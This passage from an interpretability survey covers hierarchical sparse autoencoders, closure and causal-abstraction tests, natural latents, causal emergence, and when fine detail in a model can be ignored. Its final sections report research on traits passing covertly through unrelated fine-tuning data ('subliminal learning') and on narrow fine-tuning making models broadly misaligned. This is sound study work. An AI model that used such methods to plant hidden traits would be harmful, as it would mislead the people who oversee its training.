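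This removes much of the incentive for absorption. If the smallest dictionary has no entry for "short", its "starts with S" entry has to fire on that word. All five dictionaries use the same encoder, so the general entry fires in the larger ones too. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary of 300 entries had an entry for female words and names. In a standard dictionary of 1,000 entries, the corresponding entry no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own entries. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 entries had both the general entry and the specific ones.

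The table compares Matryoshka with BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active entries per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Entries needed to represent a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Bussmann and colleagues also trained meta-autoencoders on both kinds of dictionary. These explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions for the largest BatchTopK dictionary but only 42% for Matryoshka, which suggests that its entries contain fewer combinations. Matryoshka entries were also better at isolating one concept without disturbing others. The price was about 50% more training time and the slightly worse reconstruction, though with more active entries the reconstruction did no more harm to the model's predictions than BatchTopK's. (What a reconstruction leaves out may still matter, which is a separate question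 about when fine detail is safe to ignore.)

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes how the autoencoder chooses its entries by using matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. The method picks the entry that best matches the activations, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. The remainder is perpendicular to the subtracted entry, so a narrower entry picked after a broader one needs to describe only what the broader one left out. But the broader entry comes first only if it matches the activations best. If "short" matches better than "starts with S", matching pursuit picks "short" first.

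Neither design records which entry is the parent of which. Analysts have usually inferred this from coverage, counting one entry as the parent of another if the first is active nearly every time the second is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that coverage can mislead. One of their entries fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". An entry for "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as one of its children because the time entry also fired, very weakly, on those words. Another entry, active on 20% of tokens and with no clear meaning, counted as the parent of most of the interpretable entries.

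Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They fit a linear probe to find the direction d\* that best identifies the child concept, then compute

min(d\* · d_child, d\* · d_parent)

where d_child and d_parent are the decoder directions. A high score means that both entries help to reconstruct the child concept. The political entry fails this test as a child of the time entry, while two other entries about time pass.

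Their autoencoder assigns each entry below the top level a parent and lets the entry fire only when its parent does. Like Matryoshka, it requires the upper levels to reconstruct the activations on their own. During training, it periodically moves entries that never fire to parents with a lot of remaining error. Cao and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small, giving each method about 24,000 entries.

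| Method | How it builds in levels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | nested dictionaries each reconstruct alone | much less splitting and absorption than TopK |
| Matching pursuit | chooses entries one at a time from what remains | best reconstruction, but more splitting and absorption than TopK and less interpretable entries |
| Tree SAE | an entry can fire only with its parent | close to Matryoshka on splitting and absorption, with better reconstruction, but many entries that never fire |

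Tree SAE also found many more parent and child pairs that met both conditions. Its architecture enforces coverage and its loss encourages the other condition, so the result mostly confirms that training achieved its aim. Even so, some of the pairs in the tree failed the test.

### Structure in the model or a shared assumption?

Matryoshka and Tree SAE both produce general entries with few holes. Both also minimise a sum of errors over nested sets of entries, so their results are not independent evidence that the network has levels of generality. Matching pursuit, which lacks this loss, does worse than a flat dictionary on the same measures, which suggests that the agreement comes at least partly from the shared loss.

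The analyst also chooses the levels. Bussmann and colleagues tried three, five and ten nested dictionaries. Three gave better reconstruction but more absorption, ten gave slightly less absorption but much worse reconstruction, and five was a reasonable compromise. Choosing the sizes at random during training worked about as well as fixing them. If Gemma had four levels of features, for example, one might expect some setting to stand out, but none did. The temporal dictionaries of Bhalla and colleagues, which also nest one dictionary inside another, were similarly sensitive to where the analyst put the division.

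A Matryoshka dictionary would appear ordered even on data with no hierarchy. Suppose the activations are sums of independent features, some common and some rare. The smallest dictionary reduces its error most by learning the common features, so these will come first and the rare ones later. An analyst could easily mistake this order for one that runs from general to specific.

On the other hand, the methods do find real hierarchies when they exist. Bussmann and colleagues built a toy dataset from a tree of 20 features, and the Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the true features while a standard one absorbed parents into their children. Models that play chess or Othello offer a more neutral test, because the board features are known but nobody designed them to suit nested dictionaries. On these models, the Matryoshka autoencoder did about as well as the other methods when few entries were active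 and somewhat worse when many were. That result is only weak evidence against the method, since the chess model is small and board features may not be very hierarchical.

Researchers have also looked for hierarchy in the geometry of a model's representations, without using a dictionary. Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent a WordNet category and its refinements along orthogonal directions, and sets of categories as simplices, which generalize triangles and tetrahedra to higher dimensions. This would suit a hierarchy, because a model could change which kind of animal it represents while still representing an animal.

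However, both patterns arise easily in high-dimensional spaces. In 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so they are almost orthogonal. And any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. An informative test therefore measures how much more regular real categories are than sets of randomly chosen words.

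### Telling a found hierarchy from an imposed one

Several tests could separate the two explanations, and some need only small changes to existing experiments. The simplest is to repeat the training with different seeds and check whether the same parent and child pairs recur, not just the same entries. If each entry recurred independently with a probability of 42%, as in Pythia, both members of a pair would recur about 18% of the time. Pairs from a real hierarchy should recur clearly more often than that. Frequent entries recur more often, so the comparison should use random pairs of entries with the same frequencies. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested training alone does not ensure that the same useful features reappear across training runs or levels of sparsity. The Gemma Scope dictionaries would be unsuitable for this test because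 they all started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind.

A control dataset would show how much hierarchy the method produces by itself. An analyst could generate artificial activations from independent features with realistic frequencies, train the same autoencoder on them, and count the feature pairs that pass the parent-child test. Only the number of pairs above this count in the real model would be evidence of hierarchy in the network.

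An outside taxonomy such as WordNet can provide a further check if it is not used in training or in choosing the settings. Adam and colleagues used WordNet this way when they compared their loss kernel's neighbours with WordNet's branches. A similar test of a dictionary would check whether entries for dogs and cats share a parent more often than other entries with similar frequencies and directions. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a language model may group concepts by how people use the words instead of by biological kind.

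None of these tests shows that the network uses the levels. Showing that requires interventions. If it does, removing a general feature should affect all the cases beneath it, while removing a specific feature should not affect its siblings. Chanin and colleagues did part of this when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the entry for "short". They also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the entry for a word's first letter and switching on another letter's entry. This worked better with dictionaries of about 16,000 entries than with those of about 65,000, and it worked best in layers 7 to 9. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, as one would expect if some of the general entries missed words they should cover.

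The same experiment would be more informative on a Matryoshka or Tree SAE dictionary. If switching off a parent entry changed the model's behaviour on all its children, including ones the analyst had not looked at when naming the parent, the model would be using the parent as a variable. If switching it off changed only the reconstruction, the dictionary would have imposed the hierarchy.

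## When is a coarse description self-contained?

A variable that a model uses may still not form a level of abstraction, because predicting how it will change may require finer detail. Researchers have proposed several formal tests of whether a coarse description is enough to predict such changes without that detail, mostly for systems much simpler than a language model.

### Predicting without the fine state

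Let X be the fine state of a system and Z a coarse variable computed from it. Z is informationally closed if someone who knows only the past of Z can predict its future as well as someone who knows the past of X. In terms of mutual information, for a future of any length,

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Suppose a system has three states, A, B and C, and moves from A to B or C with equal probability. We can merge B and C into a single state, D. If the system moves to A with probability 0.2 from B and from C, then it moves from D to A with probability 0.2, whichever of the two states it is in. The merged description is therefore closed, regardless of how the system moves between B and C.

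Now suppose that B moves to A with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.6, and that the system never moves between B and C. Just after the system enters D, someone who sees only D would put the chance of a move to A at 0.4. Knowing the fine state would add 0.12 bits of information about the next step. If the system is still in D one step later, it is more likely to be in B, so the chance of a move to A falls to 0.33, and after another step to 0.28. Knowing the history of D only partly makes up for not knowing the fine state, so B and C can't be merged.

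Some useless variables also pass this test. A constant is closed, and so is pure noise, because nothing in the fine state helps predict it.

### Causal and computational closure

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares a closed level to software. The result of the command c = a + b depends on the values of a and b, not on the details of the transistors. Rosas is also a co-author of the scale-aware interpretability paper.

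They describe what a level computes using computational mechanics, which studies how much of its past a process has to store to generate its future. It groups together all histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future. Each group is a causal state, and these states and the transitions between them make up the process's ε-machine. For example, suppose that in a sequence of heads and tails, tails always follows heads, and heads and tails are equally likely after tails. Then all histories that end in heads form one causal state, and all those that end in tails form another.

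A coarse variable Z has an ε-machine, built from Z's own past, and what Rosas and colleagues call a υ-machine, which groups histories of the fine state that give the same predictions for Z. The υ-machine therefore contains every fine distinction that matters for Z's future. Z is causally closed if the states of the two machines match one to one. In the three-state example, both machines have the states A and D when the probabilities are equal. When the probabilities are unequal, the υ-machine distinguishes B from C, but the ε-machine can't.

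Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure and informational closure are equivalent. An analyst who controls a causally closed variable doesn't need to control anything finer. This holds only if X includes everything relevant. They acknowledge that if part of the system is hidden, the causal states give the best available predictions, but these may not match the effects of an intervention.

Z is computationally closed if merging some states of the machine for the fine process can reproduce the machine built from coarse data. Rosas and colleagues relate this to renormalization, where the theory at one scale yields the theory at the next. For example, the coupling K' of the thinned Ising chain follows from the original coupling K alone.

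If Z depends only on the current fine state, informational closure implies computational closure. The reverse doesn't hold, because a computationally closed level can still leave out fine distinctions that affect its future. Comparing machines also identifies the useless cases above, because the machines for pure noise and for a constant each have only one state.

### Where closed levels come from

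Many physical systems have closed levels because their parts are interchangeable. In a simple model of a gas, 40 molecules occupy two connected chambers. Each step picks one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. There are about 1.1 trillion arrangements but only 41 possible values for the number of molecules in the first chamber. That number is closed because the probabilities for its next value depend only on its current value. If it is 30, for example, it falls by one with probability q × 30/40, whichever 30 molecules are in the chamber.

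The same argument works for any symmetry. If relabelling the molecules leaves every transition probability unchanged, we can group together all arrangements that differ only by a relabelling. Every arrangement in a group then has the same total probability of moving to any given other group, so the grouping is closed. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) uses this connection between symmetry and closure to explain hierarchies of closed levels.

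Symmetry is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-state example, suppose C often moved to B but B never moved to C. B and C would no longer be interchangeable, but merging them would still work as long as both moved to A with probability 0.2.

A coarse description can also wrongly seem closed if we assume more symmetry than the system has. Rosas and colleagues show that a magnet's energy is closed, assuming that rearranging its spins leaves the energy unchanged. The Ising chain doesn't satisfy this assumption. In a ring of eight spins, one down spin among seven up spins has the same energy as a block of four down spins next to four up spins, because both have two disagreeing pairs of neighbours. Flipping the lone down spin gives the lowest energy, but no single flip does so from the block of four, so knowing the energy isn't enough to predict how it will change.

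The units of a trained network usually have different weights, so exact symmetry is unlikely there. The Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, has a closed level for another reason. Its neurons take the values +1 and −1, and its weights come from m stored patterns p. The overlap between the current state X and pattern μ is

Z^μ = (1/n) Σ_i p_i^μ X_i

where n is the number of neurons. The total input to neuron j works out to Σ_μ p_j^μ Z^μ, so the next state depends on the current one only through the m overlaps. With 1,000 neurons and five patterns, five numbers are enough to predict the overlaps at the next step. However, the designer built this level in by computing the weights from five patterns, whereas training need not produce such weights. Rosas and colleagues' examples don't include a trained network, and they warn that the machines for large systems are hard to estimate from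 data.

### Swapping intermediate values

Causal abstraction starts from a proposed explanation and tests it by intervening on the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, ask when a simple algorithm is a faithful account of what a network does. (This is not the Geiger cited earlier.) Their main tool is the interchange intervention, which sets part of a network to the value it would have on another input.

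Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and we hypothesize that it first computes a + b and then adds c. To test this, we run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations that supposedly hold a + b. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), replacing those activations with the recorded ones. The hypothesized algorithm would give 9 + 3 = 12, so the network must also output 12 if the hypothesis is correct. An output of 6 would mean that replacing the activations had no effect, and 15 would mean that they carried all three numbers.

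However, a single test can be misleading, because the network would also answer 12 (1 + 11) if the activations held b + c. Recording the activations on (4, 5, 9) instead distinguishes the two hypotheses, since the answer is then 12 if they hold a + b and 15 if they hold b + c. Analysts therefore run many such tests and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

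In the stricter version, called constructive causal abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own block of network variables, and some network variables may be unused. Every intervention on a block must have the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the blocks are needed because agreement between two models under all corresponding interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

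A network may also spread one variable over many units that carry other variables too. Distributed alignment search handles this with a reversible map φ. The analyst applies φ to a layer's activations, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and applies the inverse of φ. Training adjusts φ so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original method, φ could only rotate or reflect the space of activations.

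### When the mapping is unrestricted

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be so simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with an unrestricted φ, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof covers interventions that use values arising from possible inputs. It assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that every layer has activations leading to each possible answer, and that the algorithm's steps can be assigned to layers in the right order.

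Roughly, the proof works because a layer's activations identify the input. An unrestricted map φ can therefore compute what the algorithm would compute on that input and store the result among the numbers to be swapped. After the swap, the inverse map can produce activations that lead to the right answer. The algorithm then runs in φ, so the match is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

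Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of inputs match, meaning that the inputs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They then tested maps between the network and an algorithm that first compares the inputs within each pair. With linear maps, accuracy dropped in the third layer, which could suggest that the network had finished the comparisons by then. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

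They repeated the test on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm first determines whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. With linear maps, accuracy for the largest model rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task.

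### What a restriction assumes

One reply is to allow only linear maps. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the network stores each variable in its own set of directions. The hypothesis has some support, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) found no known case of a pretrained large language model holding a causal variable in a non-linear form. But it cites small recurrent networks that do, and researchers have looked mainly with linear tools, which would probably miss such cases. Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify treating the linear maps' results on Pythia as support for the hypothesis, though they found it tempting. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

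Even when φ is linear, it can find variables that the network doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps imitate the hypothesized variable by linking causally unrelated features. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Allowing only rotations is more restrictive, but rotations failed on tasks that required a more flexible map, so this restriction risks missing real variables.

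Another reply is to require that the map work on new material. This seems the more useful restriction because it doesn't assume any particular form of representation. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another, accuracy was low. But the same maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the new material has to differ in a way that matters. An untrained network is also a necessary baseline, as it was for the probes that Allen-Zhu and Li fitted to their grammar models.

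### Variables that survive translation

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two observers, Alice and Bob, instead of a network and an algorithm. They make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants a variable that she could compute from Bob's, whatever variables he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can guarantee this only if her variable meets two conditions.

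- *Mediation.* Once the variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so it accounts for everything they share.
- *Redundancy.* X₁ alone is enough to determine the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium. Either region alone is enough to measure it, and once it is known, measuring the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about those in the other.

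The proof uses the requirement that Bob's variable also account for everything X₁ and X₂ share. Anything that can be read from both parts is shared, so Bob's variable must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable. Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if each part determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. If a variable X can be read from each part with at most ε_red bits of uncertainty, and another variable Y satisfies mediation with an error of ε_med, then Y determines X to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and notes which side comes up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side that was, so the coin's bias must determine it to within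 about 0.12 bits.

The main weakness is that natural latents often don't exist. For example, the heights of two siblings are correlated, but no quantity that accounts for the correlation can be read reliably from each height alone. The result also depends on how the observers divide the world into parts, and the theorem assumes that they divide it the same way. For a language model, the analyst would have to choose the parts, much as Koch-Janusz and Ringel had to choose a region and its environment.

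### Causal emergence

In 2013, Erik Hoel and colleagues made the stronger claim that a coarse description can have more causal power than the fine one, which they called causal emergence. They measured causal power with effective information. To compute it, the analyst sets the system to each of its states equally often and calculates the mutual information between that state and the next one. Causal emergence occurs when effective information is higher for the coarse description.

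Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random, possibly the same one. Once in the fourth, it stays there. The effective information of this fine description is 0.81 bits. Merging the first three states gives a system with two states that it never moves between, and the effective information rises to 1 bit.

The gain depends on how often the analyst sets each state. Setting all four fine states equally often puts the system in the merged group three-quarters of the time, while setting the two coarse states equally often puts it there half the time. If the coarse test also put it there three-quarters of the time, the coarse description would score 0.81 bits, the same as the fine one. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) considers the objection that the experimenter's choice creates the emergence, and *Emergence and Causality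 in Complex Systems* (2023) reports the criticism that there is no empirical reason to prefer equal frequencies. The objection seems correct in this example, because the whole gain comes from changing the frequencies.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) lists the original theory's reliance on effective information as one of its unresolved issues and proposes a revised theory. Other researchers still use effective information but also require the coarse states to predict the fine ones to a set accuracy. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) relates this requirement to closure. In its account, a coarse-graining is usable only if the errors in predicting the coarse future and in recovering the fine state from the coarse one are both small.

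### One system, different levels

In the four-state example, closure, natural latents and causal emergence all support the same two groups. The system never leaves its group, and each step erases all other information about its previous state.

They give different answers for the random walk used earlier to illustrate spectral gaps, in which a walker moves among eight units grouped into four pairs, with two pairs in each half. The table compares the levels. Its last column shows the uncertainty about where the walker started, given its position 15 steps later.

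| Level | Informationally closed | Effective information over one step | Uncertainty about the start after 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight units | yes, trivially | 1.47 bits | 2.56 of 3 bits |
| Four pairs | yes | 1.47 bits | 1.56 of 2 bits |
| Two halves | yes | 0.92 bits | 0.56 of 1 bit |

Every level satisfies closure, so closure gives no reason to prefer one. Effective information is lowest for the halves, and neither coarse level shows causal emergence. The halves come closest to being a natural latent between the walker's first and last positions, but at 0.56 bits they are still far from meeting the redundancy condition. Closure also doesn't require a spectral gap, since the pairs would remain closed even if the walker left them quickly.

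Applying these criteria from layer to layer in a trained network raises another problem, because a network normally computes each layer deterministically from the last. Suppose, as Sutter and colleagues do, that every layer keeps all inputs distinct. If the analyst can use any function to read a layer, then every property of the input can be read from every layer, so every property is informationally closed across depth, even if it is irrelevant to the network's answer. The natural latent between two layers is the whole input, which simplifies nothing. Causal emergence in its original form is impossible on the activations that these inputs produce, since each activation has exactly one cause and one effect. The unrestricted-mapping objection therefore applies to these criteria as well as to causal abstraction.

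Interpretability researchers commonly apply only one of these criteria, causal abstraction, to trained networks. Geiger and colleagues treat activation patching, sparse autoencoders and several other methods as forms of it. Hoel lists applications of causal emergence to brain scans and gene networks, and *Emergence* (2025) describes an application to protein interactions in more than 1,800 species. Wentworth and Lorell cite similarities between the representations of different networks as motivation, but they don't test for natural latents in any of those networks.

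Passages of text may be a better place than layers to look for natural latents. The slow features that Bhalla and colleagues found carry information about a text's subject at many tokens, which is roughly what redundancy requires. An analyst could test mediation by checking whether two distant passages still help predict each other once those features are known.

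## Can fine detail be ignored safely?

Closure is a demanding standard because closed variables have to predict everything about their own future. An auditor may care about only one behaviour, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and may accept a small error in predicting it. Separation of scales, the guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues hope for, suits this case. It requires that, for a given coarse description, changes confined to the discarded detail move a chosen observable X by no more than a tolerance ε. Greenspan and colleagues explicitly include changes that are improbable but potentially catastrophic.

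### Two readings of the guarantee

Suppose an analyst splits a layer's activations into a part c to keep and a part d to discard, so that the observable is a function X(c, d). The worst-case reading requires

|X(c, d′) − X(c, d)| ≤ ε

for every d and d′ within some allowed range. The average-case reading lets d and d′ vary as they do on real inputs with the same c. It requires only that the difference exceed ε with a probability of at most δ.

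Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic statement of the second kind is reasonably achievable. The strict bound, the "worst-case guarantees" in their paper's title, is a long-term goal. They expect rigorous versions to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

In the Ising chain, the effect of ignoring fine detail has a strict bound. Let X be the average value of the spin at the end of a chain with K = 1, and treat all spins 20 or more places away as discarded detail. Those spins can influence the end spin only through the nearest of them, and flipping that one changes X by 2 × (tanh K)²⁰, or about 0.009. No arrangement of the distant spins, however unlikely, can change X by more. The bound depends on short-range interactions, which a transformer lacks.

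A probabilistic bound is much weaker. If it fails for one token in a million, it will fail about a thousand times when a model writes a billion tokens. An attacker who learns which inputs cause the failures can trigger them at will.

The value of δ also depends on what the analyst assumes about rare events. Suppose the discarded part shifts X by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and ε is 0.1. If the shifts are Gaussian, the probability that one exceeds ε in size is about 10⁻²³. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only a probability of at most 1 in 100. One problem Greenspan and colleagues want to solve is that Gaussian noise assumptions fail when the inputs change.

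### Why small does not mean harmless

Analysts often discard the directions along which activations vary least. Suppose a layer has two independent components, a with variance 100 and b with variance 1, and the observable is

X = 0.1a + 5b

Each component contributes its variance times the square of its coefficient to the variance of X.

| Component | Variance | Share of activation variance | Contribution to variance of X | Share of variance of X |
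|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 99% | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 4% |
| b | 1 | 1% | 25 × 1 = 25 | 96% |

Dropping b discards 1% of the variance in the activations but 96% of the variance in X. An analyst who ranked components by their contribution to X would keep b, but this ranking requires choosing X first. For a different observable, such as a + 0.1b, a would rank above b.

Even a component's contribution to the variance of X is a poor guide to the worst case. b could fluctuate slightly on every input, or it could be zero on almost every input and 100 on one in 10,000, with practically the same variance. On those rare inputs, b raises X by 500, whereas a typically moves X by about 1.

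Random tests can also miss the worst case. If X is a linear function of 2,000 discarded directions, the most harmful change of a given size moves X about 45 (√2,000) times as far as a typical random change of that size. So if adding random noise to the discarded part has little effect, that is weak evidence for a strict bound.

### Removing small singular values

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) tested whether language models need the small singular values of their weight matrices. The researchers sorted each matrix's singular values by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, such as all the query matrices used in attention, and measured the change in perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

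In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, removing the largest tenth of the values did the most damage for every type of matrix. In the attention query, key and value matrices, removing smaller values did less damage. But in the up- and down-projection matrices, which come before and after the nonlinear function in each layer, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle groups.

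A very small singular value can be something the network learned, because training can push singular values below as well as above the range that random-matrix theory predicts for pure noise. Staats and colleagues found values both above and below this range in BERT's tenth block, and the corresponding directions matched eigenvectors of the activation covariance unusually well.

Another experiment used BERT, fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of singular values before fine-tuning left accuracy within the normal variation between training runs, but removing them afterwards made it fall sharply. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether small singular values matter, since some had fine-tuned before removing them and others had not.

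Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through these small values, and warn that removing them from an aligned model could remove its alignment. The warning is plausible, but they did not test it on a model trained to refuse harmful requests. A simpler explanation for part of the BERT result is that the network can repair the damage only when fine-tuning follows the removal.

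Even singular values that look like noise may be necessary. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. When they set 80% of the total singular-value mass in those two layers to zero, the normal network still reached 50%, but the frozen one fell to random guessing. Its later layers had learned to use the output of the random layers, so deleting part of the "noise" deleted information they needed.

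A noise threshold can identify which singular values of a weight matrix are compatible with noise, but the frozen network shows that later layers may still depend on them. This qualifies an older, more optimistic approach. *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (2023) treats a weight matrix as a structured part plus a random part, and argues that one can remove singular values below the threshold without affecting accuracy. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (2025) uses the same theory to prune image transformers.

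### Single weights that hold up a model

A detail can also be small because it involves very few parameters. Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing certain individual weights, which they called super weights, ruins a language model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, using the weight positions Yu and colleagues published. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions.

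| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

In OLMo-1B, two weights are about one in 640 million of the model's weights. The positions of the largest activation spikes don't seem to depend on the input. Across 1,000 passages, the same nine positions always produced the largest spikes, while the next most consistent position did so in only 63% of passages.

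In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projection matrices, and perplexity changed by less than 0.2%. They take this as evidence that not all language models have super weights, but it seems to show only that size is a poor way to find them. The largest weights in one of the five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were even larger than those in OLMo-1B. Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for activation spikes, a method nobody applied to these five models.

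Super weights are a reason not to describe a model by averages over its weights, since two weights in a billion would not visibly change an average. They are a weaker reason not to delete small weights, because the super weights that Subramanian and colleagues studied in OLMo-1B are among the largest 1%, so a cutoff on size would have kept them.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder discards whatever its dictionary fails to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of this error is predictable, unlike random noise, which analysts could reasonably ignore. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the activations, and it accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. A similar fit accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance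 in the error's size.

The nonlinear error is the part of the error that the map could not predict. As the dictionary grew, the nonlinear error's share of the variance stayed about the same in the middle layers of two Gemma models, provided that the average number of active entries was fixed. Larger dictionaries reduced only the predictable part there. In other layers, the nonlinear error shrank somewhat. If the pattern in the middle layers continues, no dictionary of this kind can reduce the error below a certain level, however many entries it has.

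Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error to see whether the nonlinear part contains features that the dictionary has not yet learned. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret. The difference is modest but fits their view that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features.

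Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the reconstruction, the loss rose, and adding back either part lowered it again roughly in proportion to that part's size. The average increase in loss from ignoring the error is therefore fairly predictable. The experiment doesn't show whether ignoring it does much more harm on particular inputs or to particular behaviours.

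Researchers also disagreed about whether these errors are unusually harmful. Gurnee reported in 2024 that they raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. Later work, which Engels and colleagues describe, found that the difference disappears if the comparison uses the direction between two real activations instead of a random direction. Changes in most random directions probably have little effect on a network, so comparing the errors with them makes the errors look worse than they are. The fairer comparison suggests that the errors do about as much harm as ordinary changes in the activations, which is still too much to treat as noise.

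### Small updates that change behaviour

The guarantee would also be useful for deciding whether a small change to a model's weights can be ignored. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune a model with few parameters. It leaves the original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here r is the rank, the number of independent directions in the update, and α sets the update's size. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-8 update has 65,536 adjustable numbers, 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

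Cloud and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to study subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to that trait. For example, they told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on these numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines when this happens, mainly using the open model Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 number sequences per experiment.

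The effect was usually strongest at an intermediate rank, which varied with the animal, and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. In one experiment, students were trained on data from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. At rank 32, these students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers when tested with the same prompt, against 8.9% for the original model. The figure was 12.9% with an empty prompt and 19.9% with a ChatGPT prompt, close to the 18.8% for students trained without any system prompt.

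When the trait did transfer, the update's first singular vector alone reproduced most of the effect at ranks below 64. However, Nief and colleagues report no sharp drop after the first singular value, so looking for a spectral gap would not have identified this direction. The effect also depended heavily on a few tokens. Applying the update only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt preserved most of the effect, while applying it everywhere else produced little.

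The title's claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA is well supported for these open models, but less so in general. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, which they fine-tuned through a service that doesn't disclose its method. Even if the effect is an artefact, the update isn't safe to ignore, because developers use LoRA.

Fine-tuning can give a model a harmless fondness for wolves, but it can also have dangerous side effects. Nief and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned. Here "narrow" describes the training material, so the result alone doesn't show that a small change to the weights is enough to cause misalignment.

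### Where removing detail costs little

Networks also tolerate the deletion of many weights surprisingly well. *SwiftPrune* (2025) compares three methods for pruning (setting weights to zero) on LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. It reports perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy over six multiple-choice tests.

| Weights removed | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
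| none | 9.36 | 64.10% |
| 10% | 9.38 to 10.44 | 63.60% to 64.36% |
| 20% | 9.56 to 9.67 | 63.72% to 63.97% |
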